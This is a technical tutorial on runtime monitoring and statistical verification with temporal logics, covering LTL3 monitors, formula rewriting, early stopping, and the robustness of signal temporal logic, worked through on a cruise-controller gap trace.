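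An engineer watching a running system may want more information than a verdict that always stays at ?. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, therefore divide ? into "presumably true" and "presumably false", using the finite-trace verdict to choose between them. The request formula is presumably true when every request so far has been granted, and presumably false while a request is waiting. These verdicts can change with the next observation.

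Some formulas change meaning on finite traces. On an infinite trace, G F(d ≥ 10) means that the gap is at least 10 metres infinitely often. On a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, a formula of this form depends only on the last state. The cruise-controller trace satisfies it despite the dips because the final reading is 12 metres. F G(d ≥ 10) normally means that the gap eventually stays at 10 metres or more, but on a finite trace it means the same as G F(d ≥ 10).

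Sampling-based verification avoids these differences by using bounded formulas and recording each run past the formula's horizon, so that all the views agree. The differences matter again when a run stops before the horizon. In the earlier example, counting the stalled simulations first as passes and then as failures amounts to applying the weak view and then the strong view.

### Building an automaton

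An automaton has a finite set of states and moves between them as it reads a trace. It reads only whether each atomic predicate is true, not the gap itself. Bauer and colleagues construct an automaton that returns the LTL3 verdict after every observation. Their example is a common problem in C++ programs, where a thread may start before the program has finished initialising the resources it needs. The requirement is ¬spawn U init, which means no thread starts until initialisation is complete.

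The first step is to translate the formula and its negation into two Büchi automata, using a standard algorithm. A Büchi automaton reads infinite traces and accepts a trace if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. It may have several possible moves for the same observation, or none. The automaton for ¬spawn U init can stay in a waiting state as long as no thread starts, and it can enter a final state when initialisation is complete. The automaton for the negation can wait as long as initialisation is incomplete, and it moves to its own final state if a thread starts during that time.

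**Step 2 marks the states from which acceptance is still possible.** An algorithm checks whether each state has some infinite continuation that leads to acceptance, and in this example they all do. If the automaton for the formula can't be in any marked state after a finite prefix, no continuation satisfies the formula, so the prefix is bad. If the automaton for the negation can't be in any marked state, no continuation violates the formula, so the prefix is good.

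The third step makes both automata deterministic, so that each has exactly one move from each state for each observation. The algorithm treats every set of old states as a single new state. After each observation, the new automaton is in the state that represents all the states the old one could be in.

The fourth step runs both automata together and combines their verdicts. The monitor returns false if the automaton for the formula has no marked state left, true if the automaton for the negation has none left, and ? otherwise. A standard algorithm then merges states that behave identically.

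The finished monitor for the C++ requirement has three states, one for each verdict. Until a thread starts or initialisation finishes, both automata still have a possible move, and the verdict is ? (inconclusive). If a thread starts before initialisation finishes, the automaton for the formula has no possible move, and the verdict is false. If initialisation finishes first, the automaton for the negation has no possible move, and the verdict is true.

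The marks in step 2 matter when a formula contains a hidden contradiction. Suppose two engineers each add a rule about a warning light, and the result is G(warning → (F stopped ∧ G ¬stopped)). Once the light comes on, the car must eventually stop and also never stop. No continuation can do both, so the formula is violated as soon as the light comes on. An automaton without marks could keep taking transitions as if the car might still satisfy the formula, but the marks let the monitor return false immediately.

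### How large the automaton gets

For a formula of length n, step 1 can produce about 2ⁿ states, and step 3 can raise the number to about 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Kupferman and Vardi prove that no construction can avoid this kind of growth for all formulas. Their example is a formula about a stream of k-bit blocks followed by a marker. It is true if the k bits after the marker repeat an earlier block, or if no complete block comes directly after the marker. The formula's length grows only with the square of k, but by the time the marker arrives, a deterministic automaton must have recorded which of the 2ᵏ possible blocks have occurred. If k is five, there are 32 possible blocks and 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible sets of them.

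Real requirements usually need much smaller monitors than the worst case. Bauer and colleagues found that for the 54 formulas in their collection that a monitor can settle, the monitor's number of states was about the same as the formula's length. Every monitor was smaller than the two Büchi automata it was built from. Their software can also skip step 3 and track the set of possible states during the run. This avoids the second exponential increase, because one run visits only some of the possible sets.

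Time bounds can also make an automaton large. An automaton for F[0,1000000] arrived needs about a million states to track the seconds left, although the bound takes only 20 binary digits to write. Each additional digit doubles the number of states, so the automaton is exponentially larger than the formula. For this formula, a program can instead store the remaining time in a 20-bit counter.

A single counter isn't enough when many deadlines run at once. For example, the formula G[0,1000](p → F[20,20] q) means that q must hold exactly 20 seconds after every p. The automaton has to track in which of the last 20 seconds p was true. That gives 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million states, for a delay that takes five binary digits to write. A delay of 40 seconds, which takes six digits, would give about a trillion. A string of 20 bits, one for each second, holds the same information as the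 million states, and the bit-vector monitors of Johannsen and colleagues store truth values this way.

### Rewriting the formula after each observation

Instead of preparing every state in advance, a monitor can keep the formula itself in memory and rewrite it after each observation into what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. Kosaian and colleagues verified a method of this kind for MLTL. With one reading per second, the rules are as follows, where φ′ stands for the rewritten form of φ:

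- An atomic predicate becomes true or false, depending on the reading.
- For "not", "and" and "or", the monitor rewrites the parts and simplifies the result. For example, "true and φ" becomes φ, and "false and φ" becomes false.
- φ₁ U[0,t] φ₂ becomes φ₂′ ∨ (φ₁′ ∧ φ₁ U[0,t−1] φ₂). If t is 0, it becomes φ₂′.

Under the last rule, the until formula holds if φ₂ holds now, or if φ₁ holds now and the until formula holds from the next second with one second less to go. Applied to the abbreviations, the rule turns F[0,t] φ into φ′ ∨ F[0,t−1] φ, and G[0,t] φ into φ′ ∧ G[0,t−1] φ. Kupferman and Vardi use the same rule without the time bound to translate LTL into automata.

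Requirement B has the short form G[0,6] F[0,2] r, where r stands for d ≥ 10. On the cruise-controller trace, the monitor rewrites it like this:

| Second | Gap (m) | What must hold from the next second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | G[0,5] F[0,2] r |
| 1 | 12 | G[0,4] F[0,2] r |
| 2 | 9 | F[0,1] r ∧ G[0,3] F[0,2] r |
| 3 | 8 | F[0,0] r ∧ G[0,2] F[0,2] r |
| 4 | 11 | G[0,1] F[0,2] r |
| 5 | 13 | G[0,0] F[0,2] r |
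| 6 | 9.5 | F[0,1] r |
| 7 | 10.5 | true |

The dip at second 2 adds F[0,1] r, so the gap has to recover at second 3 or 4. It doesn't recover at second 3, which leaves F[0,0] r and makes second 4 the last chance. The low reading at second 3 also creates a deadline at second 5, but the monitor can drop it because a recovery at second 4 would meet both deadlines. At second 4 the gap is 11 metres, so the monitor removes the obligation. The verdict becomes final at second 7, one second before the horizon, because the last dip has ended and no new dip can count.

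If the gap at second 4 were 9.9 metres instead of 11, F[0,0] r would become false, making the whole formula false. The violation would be final at second 4, with half the run left, because no later gap could change the result.

Rewriting can also produce an automaton. If the monitor merges equivalent formulas, starting from B and trying every possible sequence of readings produces only 20 different formulas, including "true" and "false". Making each of them a state gives the automaton for B. The rewriting monitor creates only the formulas that come up on the actual trace, so it doesn't have to build the rest. But it does more work at each step than the automaton, and its formula can grow during the run if it doesn't remove redundant parts such as the second deadline above.

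Simple rewriting may also return a verdict later than the automaton would. With the contradictory warning-light formula, once the light comes on, the monitor is left with F stopped ∧ G ¬stopped. The simplification rules don't reduce this to false, so if the car never stops, the monitor never returns a verdict. Kupferman and Vardi call a bad prefix informative if it contains the whole explanation of the violation. A prefix that ends when the light comes on is bad but not informative, because the explanation also depends on the contradiction between the two rules. Kupferman and Vardi expect few such formulas in practice, since they contain redundant parts.

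A monitor could detect a hidden contradiction by checking after each rewrite whether any trace can still satisfy the remaining formula, but that check can take a great deal of computation. The check is optional for bounded formulas, because their time bounds count down with every observation and rewriting always reaches true or false by the horizon. An undetected contradiction makes the simulation run longer but doesn't change the verdict.

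### Stopping a run at a final verdict

The simulator can stop a run once the verdict is final. A final verdict holds for every continuation of the run, so the run adds the same 1 or 0 to the count as it would have if it had continued to the horizon. Stopping early therefore doesn't change the estimate x/n.

The time saved by stopping early depends on the requirement. A run that violates A can end early, but a run that satisfies it has to last the full eight seconds. If one run in 10,000 fails, stopping early saves at most 0.01% of the simulated time. For F[0,60] arrived, successful runs end early and failures last the full minute, so a controller that usually arrives in 20 seconds needs only about a third of the simulated time.

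Early stopping can introduce bias if the engineer counts runs in the order they finish. Suppose 1,000 simulations of the cruise controller start in parallel, and 20 violate A in the first four seconds. If the engineer stops all the simulations then and counts only the finished runs, the estimated failure rate is 100%, because no run can satisfy A before second 8. The engineer should decide in advance which runs to count and wait for all of them.

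### Properties without a time bound

A simulator that checks F(arrived), which means the car eventually arrives, can stop when the car arrives. It needs another stopping condition for runs in which the car hasn't arrived.

Research on this problem mostly concerns Markov chains, which are systems with a finite number of states where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. With probability 1, a run of such a chain eventually enters a closed set of states (a bottom strongly connected component), which it can never leave and in which it keeps returning to every state. If this set doesn't contain the destination, the run can no longer reach it. The difficulty is telling from the states seen so far whether the run has entered a closed set.

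*Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, by Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, reviews earlier methods and proposes a new one. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha published the first solution in 2005. From a state that might be a dead end, their method runs more simulations to see whether any reaches the destination. To keep these simulations finite, it gives each one a small probability of ending at every step. Younes and Simmons observed that this works only for chains without loops.

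Younes, Clarke and Zuliani proposed two methods in 2010. One also stops runs at random, but it relies on the chain's second-largest eigenvalue, which is related to how quickly the effect of the chain's starting state fades. Computing this eigenvalue is as hard as the verification problem itself. The other uses the chain's topology, the complete record of which states can follow which, to remove all potentially infinite runs.

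| Method | What it needs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Sen, Viswanathan and Agha | new simulations from states that a run reaches | chain must have no loops |
| Younes, Clarke and Zuliani, random stopping | second-largest eigenvalue | guarantee holds only in the limit |
| Younes, Clarke and Zuliani, topology | map of all possible transitions | must process the whole state space |
| Daca and colleagues | lower bound on the smallest transition probability | slow if closed sets are large or hard to reach |

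The method of Daca and colleagues detects when a run keeps revisiting the same set of states. Suppose a run has been alternating between two states, and every possible transition in the chain has probability at least 0.01. If one of the two states had an exit, the run would take it with probability at least 0.01 on each visit, so the probability of missing it on 500 visits is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. After 500 visits to each state, the simulator can treat the set as closed.

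A run may pass through several sets of states that look closed before it reaches one that is closed, and the method could wrongly accept any of the earlier ones. The method therefore requires more visits to each state every time a new candidate set appears. It halves the permitted probability of error with each candidate, so the total stays below the limit however many there are. If the limit for one run is 0.001, the first candidate needs 757 visits to each state and the second needs 826.

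Unlike a final verdict, this kind of verdict can be wrong, so stopping on it biases the estimate, but by at most δ, the permitted probability of a mistake in one run. If p is the true probability of arriving, the average result lies between p − δ and p. It can't exceed p because a run counts as a success only if it has actually arrived. The statistical test can then allow for this error.

Daca and colleagues tested their method on standard benchmarks with a limit of 15 minutes. On a benchmark with about 1.7 quadrillion states, their method finished in 31 seconds, while an exact numerical method and the two methods of Younes, Clarke and Zuliani ran out of time. But their method ran out of time on an artificial chain with only 39 states, which the numerical method solved in two seconds.

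A neural controller with continuous states seldom meets the requirements of these methods. The gap and the speeds are real numbers, so a run almost never returns to exactly the same state, and counting visits can't identify a closed set. If the noise is also continuous, each next state has probability zero, so there is no smallest positive transition probability. Mapping all possible transitions would require the kind of reachability analysis that is already too difficult for large networks. The number of states on a computer is finite, but a single 64-bit variable can have up to 2⁶⁴ values.

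Rounding the gap to whole metres produces a finite number of states but usually not a Markov chain. The probability that a rounded gap of 9 metres will next be 8 depends on both cars' speeds and the exact gap, which can't be recovered from the rounded value. The guarantees for Markov chains then no longer apply.

Even with a working method for unbounded requirements, the probability it gives may be useless for comparing controllers. Suppose that under one controller, every hour of driving carries a probability of at least one in a million that the gap falls below 5 metres, whatever happened before. Then G(d ≥ 5) has probability 0. It also has probability 0 under a controller whose hourly probability is one in ten, so only a requirement with a time bound can distinguish the two.

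## How does signal temporal logic score a trace?

Two traces can satisfy the same requirement by very different margins. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, plot two signals that must rise above 10 within two time units whenever they drop below −10. Both do, but one only barely, and a little added noise makes it fail. A monitor that returns only true or false gives both original signals the same result, so an engineer can't tell which one is close to failing.

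Signal temporal logic gives each trace a number called its robustness. The number is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if the trace violates it. Its size is the margin by which the trace can change before the verdict flips.

### Formulas over real-valued signals

Engineers usually write the formulas in signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Ničković (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced for traces whose values are real numbers. The logic had practical origins in chip design, where voltages vary continuously while digital signals switch on and off. Ničković (2008), in *Checking Timed and Hybrid Properties*, used it to check simulations of a flash memory cell and a memory interface. The grammar is short:

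φ ::= f(x₁, …, xₙ) ≥ 0 | ¬φ₁ | (φ₁ ∧ φ₂) | (φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂)

"Or", "eventually" and "always" are abbreviations, as before. There are three differences from bounded linear temporal logic:

- An atomic predicate can apply any real-valued function f to the state, whereas a BLTL predicate compares one variable with one constant. For example, d − 2v ≥ 0 means that the gap d is at least the distance the car covers in two seconds at speed v. In a robot example from Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, the function measures the distance to a wifi router.
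- An interval can start later than the present, as in MTL.
- The signal has a value at every real-numbered time, not only at separate steps.

STL also permits infinite intervals, but sampling needs finite ones, as with any temporal logic. In a later article, Maler and Ničković give a typical requirement that when a trigger switches on, the absolute value of a signal x must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. In STL this is G(trigger rises → F[0,600] G[0,300] (|x| < 1)), and the outer G also needs a finite bound if the formula is for sampling.

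Signal temporal logic keeps the true-or-false meaning of BLTL. A predicate is true at time t if f is at least 0 at t. For φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ to be true at t, φ₂ must be true at some time t′ between t+a and t+b, and φ₁ must hold from t until t′, not only from t+a.

### The distance to the opposite verdict

The most direct way to define a margin is to measure how far a trace is from the nearest trace with the opposite verdict. This requires a distance between traces. Fainekos and Pappas use the largest difference at any moment:

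dist(σ, σ′) = the largest value of |σ(t) − σ′(t)| over all times t

If two recordings of the gap differ by 0.2 metres at most times and by 0.7 metres once, their distance is 0.7 metres. The robustness degree of a trace σ for a formula φ is then

- the distance from σ to the nearest trace that violates φ, if σ satisfies φ;
- minus the distance from σ to the nearest trace that satisfies φ, if σ violates φ.

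There may be no nearest violating trace, because the distances to violating traces can approach a lower limit without reaching it. The definition uses that limit.

For requirement A, G[0,8](d ≥ 5), the cruise-controller trace has a robustness degree of 3 metres. The gap is smallest at second 3, where it is 8 metres, and the smallest change that violates the requirement is lowering that reading to just under 5.

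For most formulas the degree is much harder to find. According to Fainekos and Pappas, the set of satisfying signals in continuous time cannot be computed or written down analytically. With a finite list of readings, one can go through every combination of truth values that the predicates could have at every reading, keep the combinations that satisfy the formula, and measure the distance to each, but this is impractical. Requirements A and B together use two predicates, so nine readings give 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations. A thousand readings give 2²⁰⁰⁰, a number with more than 600 digits.

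An algorithm that quickly computes robustness degrees for every formula is unlikely to exist. If a formula is true of every trace, no trace violates it, so every trace has an infinite robustness degree. A program that computed these degrees could therefore recognise every tautology, and nobody knows an algorithm that does this quickly for all formulas.

For this reason, tools nearly always compute something simpler than the exact distance. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) calls the exact distance hard to evaluate, *Robustness Analysis for Value-Freezing Signal Temporal Logic* (2013) calls it infeasible to compute, and both use a recursive score instead.

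### Computing robustness from the formula

The recursive score has several names. Fainekos and Pappas call it the "robustness estimate", and most later papers call it "robustness". *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) calls it the "spatial robustness degree", although the score isn't the exact distance.

Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, show how little the score differs from ordinary logic. Write +1 for true and −1 for false. Then "not" changes the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value in its interval and "eventually" the largest. A predicate contributes only the sign of f. To get a score, keep the value of f itself and leave all the other rules unchanged. Writing ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of φ at time t, the rules are:

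| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | the value of f at time t |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | the smaller of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | the larger of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | the largest value, over t′ from t+a to t+b, of: the smaller of ρ(φ₂, t′) and the smallest ρ(φ₁, t″) for t ≤ t″ < t′ |

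The predicate d ≥ 5 is the same as d − 5 ≥ 0, so its robustness is d − 5. A gap of 8 metres gives 3, and a gap of 4 metres gives −1.

The rule for "until" takes some practice. The formula (d ≥ 8) U[0,2] (d ≥ 10) is true at second 2 of the cruise-controller trace, where the next readings are 9, 8 and 11 metres. There are three moments at which the gap could count as having recovered:

- **Second 2:** d − 10 is −1, and there are no earlier moments to check, so the value is −1.
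- **Second 3:** d − 10 is −2, and d − 8 was 1 at second 2. The smaller number is −2.
- **Second 4:** d − 10 is 1, but d − 8 was 1 at second 2 and 0 at second 3. The smallest of these numbers is 0.

The largest of −1, −2 and 0 is 0, so the formula has robustness 0.

Published definitions of "until" differ on whether φ₁ must still hold at the moment φ₂ becomes true. Donzé and Maler require it in their true-or-false definition but not in their score. This requirement doesn't affect the score for continuous signals, but it can for separate readings. If the gap is 9 metres and then 11, (d < 10) U[0,1] (d ≥ 10) has robustness 1. But the formula is false under the stricter true-or-false definition, because the gap can't be below 10 and at least 10 at once. The score and the verdict should therefore use the same convention.

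### The scores of requirements A and B

The score for requirement A is the smallest value of d − 5. Requirement B has the short form G[0,6] F[0,2] (d ≥ 10). Each window of three consecutive readings has a largest value of d − 10, and the score for requirement B is the smallest of these values.

| Second | Gap d (m) | d − 5 | d − 10 | Largest d − 10 in the window starting here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
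| 0 | 14 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 12 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | −1 | **1** |
| 3 | 8 | **3** | −2 | 3 |
| 4 | 11 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 13 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 9.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 7 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | – |
| 8 | 12 | 7 | 2 | – |

A has robustness 3, from second 3. B has robustness 1, from the window that starts at second 2. The conjunction A ∧ B takes the smaller of the two values, so its robustness is also 1.

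The longer form of B has the same score, because each window already includes the present reading.

The calculation also shows which reading determines each score. In the window starting at second 2, the gap is 9, then 8, then 11 metres, and only the last of these is at least 10, so B's score comes from second 4. The smallest gap, at second 3, determines A's score but doesn't affect B's. Lowering the reading at second 4 to 9.9 metres makes B fail, with robustness −0.1. B still passes if every reading is wrong by less than 1 metre. If the distance sensor is accurate to within half a metre, the true gaps at these nine moments also satisfied both requirements.

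A run in which the gap shrinks to 5.01 metres has robustness 0.01 for A, compared with 3 for this one.

### Soundness, and why zero settles nothing

The sign of the score is useful only if it always agrees with the verdict. This property is soundness:

**Theorem.** At time t, the trace satisfies φ if ρ(φ, t) > 0 and violates φ if ρ(φ, t) < 0.

The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula.

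- **Predicates.** The robustness of f(x) ≥ 0 is f. If f is positive, the predicate is true, and if f is negative, it is false.
- **Negation.** If ¬φ has positive robustness, φ has negative robustness. By the induction assumption φ is false, so ¬φ is true. The negative case is the same with the signs reversed.
- **And.** If the smaller of two numbers is positive, both are, so both parts are true. If the smaller is negative, at least one part is false, and so is the conjunction.
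- **Until.** If the robustness is positive, there is some t′ in the interval for which φ₂ has positive robustness at t′ and φ₁ has positive robustness at every earlier moment from t on. The formula is therefore true. If the robustness is negative, then for every t′ either φ₂ has negative robustness at t′ or φ₁ has negative robustness at some earlier moment. No t′ meets the definition, so the formula is false.

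"Or", "always" and "eventually" abbreviate formulas built from these, which completes the proof.

The theorem excludes a score of 0 because a formula with that score can be true or false. The "until" formula above has robustness 0 at second 2 and is true. With d > 8 in place of d ≥ 8, it is false because the gap is exactly 8 metres at second 3, but its robustness is still 0. The score measures only the distance to a threshold, so a score of 0 doesn't show whether the threshold value itself is allowed. Donzé and Maler treat 0 as satisfied. When the gap is exactly 5 metres, this is correct for d ≥ 5 but incorrect for ¬(d ≥ 5), which also has robustness 0.

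*Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states soundness as follows: a trace satisfies a formula if and only if its score is positive. But under the paper's definitions, a value exactly on the threshold satisfies a predicate with robustness 0, so a positive score implies satisfaction but the converse fails. In a sampling run, a monitor that gets a score of 0 should evaluate the formula with the true-or-false rules.

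### Why robustness never exceeds the true distance

Robustness is also a safe estimate of the robustness degree. The proof starts from a useful fact about how the score responds to changes. Suppose that two traces differ by at most ε at every moment and that each predicate compares one variable with a constant. The values of every predicate then differ by at most ε. "Not" preserves the size of the difference. If every number in a list changes by at most ε, the smallest number changes by at most ε, and so does the largest. All the rules in the table are built from these operations, so the robustness of the whole formula also differs by at most ε:

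|ρ(φ, σ) − ρ(φ, σ′)| ≤ dist(σ, σ′)

Mathematicians call this Lipschitz continuity, here with constant 1. In *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-Time Systems*, Das, Monir and colleagues (2026) prove a version for any predicates whose functions are Lipschitz continuous. If each function changes by at most L per unit of change in the state, the score does too.

Now take a trace σ that satisfies φ and any trace σ′ that violates it. By soundness, the robustness of σ is at least 0 and that of σ′ is at most 0. The two scores differ by at most dist(σ, σ′), so the robustness of σ alone can't be larger than that. This is true for every violating trace, however close, so the robustness of σ is at most its robustness degree. Exchanging "satisfies" and "violates" gives the same result for negative scores. Therefore

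|robustness| ≤ |robustness degree|

Fainekos and Pappas proved this bound for metric temporal logic. Donzé and Maler stated the corresponding guarantee for STL without a proof, and Chen and colleagues proved it.

A formula's robustness can differ from the robustness degree. Suppose two roadside cameras must keep a car in view. Measured from the middle of the road, camera 1 covers positions from −1 to 2 metres and camera 2 covers positions from −2 to 1. The requirement is G[0,8] of "camera 1 sees the car or camera 2 sees the car". A car that stays at position 0 is 1 metre from the nearest edge of each camera's view, so each part of the "or" has robustness 1, and so does the whole formula. But together the cameras cover −2 to 2 metres, so the car would have to move 2 metres to leave both views, and the robustness degree is 2. The numbers come from an example by Fainekos and Pappas.

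The "or" rule causes the difference because it treats each camera's margin separately and doesn't account for one camera taking over where the other stops. If one camera covers everything left of the middle and the other covers everything right of it, a car exactly in the middle has robustness 0, although one of the cameras will see it wherever it goes, so the robustness degree is infinite. Tautologies produce the same kind of difference. The formula F[0,8](d ≥ 5 ∨ ¬(d ≥ 5)) has robustness 9 on the cruise-controller trace, because the gap is 14 metres at second 0, but no change to the trace could violate the formula.

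An underestimate is the safer error. If the robustness is 1, every trace less than 1 away has the same verdict, and perhaps some traces further away do too. Fainekos and Pappas point out that one simulation can therefore cover a family of runs. If an engineer can show that small changes in the starting conditions keep the gap within 0.8 metres of the simulated trace, they know that all of those runs satisfy B without simulating them.

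For some formulas robustness is exact. Fainekos and Pappas prove this for satisfied formulas that contain only predicates, "and" and "always", with negation allowed only directly on a predicate. Requirement A has this form. Requirement B doesn't, because it contains "eventually", but its score is still exact because both requirements only set minimums for the gap. Subtracting the same amount from every reading therefore lowers the score by exactly that amount. Subtracting slightly more than 1 metre from every reading makes B's score negative, so there are violating traces at distances arbitrarily close to 1 metre.

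### What the number means

The score has the units of its predicates. A's robustness of 3 and B's robustness of 1 are both in metres, so it makes sense to take the smaller one for A ∧ B. If we add a speed limit, the score depends on which units we choose. Suppose the car must also stay at or below 30 metres per second, and its top speed in this run is 28. The speed requirement has robustness 2, in metres per second, so its conjunction with A alone has robustness 2, the smaller of 3 metres and 2 metres per second. In kilometres per hour, the limit is 108 and the top speed is 100.8, so the speed requirement has robustness 7.2 and A now determines the conjunction's score, which is 3, although the driving and the verdict are the same.

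Rewriting a predicate can also change its score. The conditions d ≥ 5, 100d ≥ 500 and d³ ≥ 125 are true for exactly the same gaps, but a gap of 8 metres gives them robustness 3, 300 and 387. Multiplying a predicate by a positive constant multiplies its score by the same constant. Cubing makes an extra metre add more to the score when the gap is already large. An engineer should therefore choose the functions before comparing scores, and should be cautious when comparing scores from different papers.

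When a predicate combines several variables, the guarantee applies to the value of f rather than to each variable. For example, the two-second rule d − 2v ≥ 0 has robustness 6 when the gap is 56 metres and the speed is 25 metres per second. If the measured gap is too high by ε metres and the measured speed is too low by ε metres per second, the errors add up to 3ε in d − 2v, so the verdict is guaranteed to be correct only while ε is at most 2. Donzé and Maler state their guarantee in terms of such predicate values, which they call secondary signals. Fainekos and Pappas instead give each predicate the distance from the current state to the boundary where its truth value changes. If distance is measured as the larger of the changes in gap and speed, this method gives 2 directly, but it requires a distance calculation for every predicate.

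### A small change in the trace, and a small change in the system

Lipschitz continuity limits how much the score can change for a given change in the trace. It doesn't limit how much the score can change for a given change in a system input, such as the initial gap or the lead driver's braking, because a small change in an input may produce a completely different trace.

Suppose the cruise controller brakes hard whenever a reading is 8 metres or less. At second 3 the gap is exactly 8 metres, so the controller brakes and the gap grows to 11 metres at second 4. If the car had started 1 centimetre further back, the reading might have been 8.01 metres. The controller wouldn't have braked hard, and the gap might have shrunk to 4 metres by second 4. That centimetre would change A's score from 3 to −1. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because the controller's different responses put the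 two traces 7 metres apart at second 4.

Even without any switches, small disturbances can accumulate. If the car ahead had been 0.25 metres per second slower throughout and the controller hadn't reacted, the gap would have been 1 metre smaller at second 4 and 2 metres smaller at second 8. B's margin of 1 metre would be gone, and any larger difference in speed would violate B.

Das and colleagues distinguish the robustness of a trace from the resilience of a system. Resilience is the largest disturbance under which every run from a given starting state still satisfies the formula. They find a lower bound on it by calculating how far a disturbance of a given size can push the trace, then checking whether the formula still holds throughout that range. Calculating this bound requires equations for the system, whereas robustness can be calculated from the recorded trace alone.

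### Shifts in time

The score of a trace depends on how large or small its values are, but hardly at all on how close they come to a deadline. Donzé and Maler illustrate this with three signals that must become positive at some point within an interval. One is positive for much of the interval, one has a short spike, and one becomes positive just before the deadline. All three reach the same maximum, so they have the same robustness score, even though a slight delay would make the last one miss the deadline.

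They propose time robustness, which measures how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes. There are two versions, one for delays and one for events that come early. For an atomic predicate at time t:

- The delay score is how long the predicate has already had its current truth value.
- The early score is how long it will keep that value.

Both are positive if the predicate is true and negative if it is false. The rules for "not", "and", "or" and the temporal operators are the same as before, using minimum and maximum values.

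Suppose the formula is F[0,60] arrived, and the car arrives at second 55 and stays there. At second 60, "arrived" has been true for 5 seconds, longer than at any earlier moment in the interval. The delay score is therefore 5, and a delay shorter than 5 seconds wouldn't change the verdict. If the car arrives at second 63 instead, "arrived" is false at second 60 and stays false for another 3 seconds. The early score is then −3, meaning the car is 3 seconds late. Ordinary robustness doesn't measure either margin, because "arrived" is only true or false.

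The two kinds of margin can be very different. Requirement B has a robustness of 1 metre but a delay score of 0, because the recovery at second 4 comes at the last permitted moment.

Donzé and Maler also combine the two margins by raising every threshold by some amount c and computing the time robustness again. Requiring a larger margin in metres can leave less room for delay. For F[0,2] (d ≥ 10) at second 3, the deadline is second 5 and the gap is already 11 metres at second 4, so the recovery could come one second later. With c = 3 the condition becomes d ≥ 13, which is true only from second 5, so no delay is possible.

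*Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes synchronous time shifts, which move all predicates by the same amount, from asynchronous ones, which can move each predicate by a different amount. Suppose at least one of two sensors must be working at second 8. Sensor 1 works until second 10, and sensor 2 starts at second 9. Because these schedules overlap, shifting both by the same amount always leaves at least one sensor working, so the tolerance for synchronous shifts is infinite. But if sensor 1's schedule moves more than 2 seconds earlier and sensor 2's doesn't move, neither sensor is working at second 8. The tolerance for asynchronous shifts is therefore 2 seconds.

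The synchronous score is always at least as large in magnitude as the asynchronous one, and Rodionova and colleagues prove that both are sound. As with ordinary robustness, a score of 0 doesn't show whether the trace satisfies the formula. The appropriate version depends on the cause of the delay. The synchronous score suits a train journey that starts late, because all its events shift together, while the asynchronous score suits two robots that have to meet but can be late independently of each other. Rodionova and colleagues also design controllers that maximise these scores, and find the synchronous version easier to compute with.

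### Total durations

Requirement B limits how long each dip below 10 metres can last, but not the total time the car spends below 10 metres. A car could repeatedly dip for two seconds and recover for one, for the whole drive, and still meet the requirement. Some real requirements do limit the total. For example, an electrical standard that Chen and colleagues cite allows small power sources connected to the grid to push the voltage above 1.7 times its normal peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in any minute, whether in one burst or many.

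Chen and colleagues therefore add an operator to STL, C^τ_[a,b] φ, which means that φ is true for at least τ time steps in the interval, not necessarily in a row. The operator sets only a minimum, so an upper limit on how long a condition holds must be written as a minimum for its opposite. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a minute has 600,000 steps, and the voltage rule requires the voltage to be below the limit for at least 600,000 − 16 of them.

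To find the robustness, sort the scores of φ in the interval from largest to smallest and take the one in position τ. In the cruise-controller trace, the values of d − 10 in this order are 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1 and −2. The requirement that the gap be at least 10 metres in at least six of the nine readings therefore has robustness 0.5, from the reading of 10.5 metres at second 7. Requiring only one reading gives 4, the same as "eventually", and requiring all nine gives −2, the same as "always". (One worked example in the paper has a score of 4 where this rule gives 3.)

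STL can express such requirements when readings come at fixed times, although Chen and colleagues regard them as beyond its reach. The formula lists every permitted combination, such as all 84 ways to choose six readings out of nine, and joins them with "or". Under the ordinary rules, it gets the same score, 0.5. But for 600,000 steps the formula would be far too long to write or check, whereas the new operator needs only a sorted list of scores.

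## How is the score computed from recorded samples, after a run or during it?

Requirements A and B were easy to score by hand because the trace had nine readings, but simulated traces usually have thousands. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's competition in falsification, the search for inputs that make a system violate its requirement. The models use a sample step of 0.01 seconds, so a 100-second run produces about 10,000 readings, and a tool may simulate a model up to 1,500 times in each attempt at a requirement. At that scale, a slow scoring method can take longer than the simulations.

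### From the predicates upward

A formula is a tree, with the atomic predicates as leaves and the outermost operator as the root. To score a finished recording, a program works up from the leaves and computes a list of scores for each part of the formula, one for every moment at which a larger part uses it. Scoring requirement B, G[0,6] F[0,2] (d ≥ 10), takes three lists: d − 10 at all nine seconds, the score of "eventually" at seconds 0 to 6, and the score of "always" at second 0.

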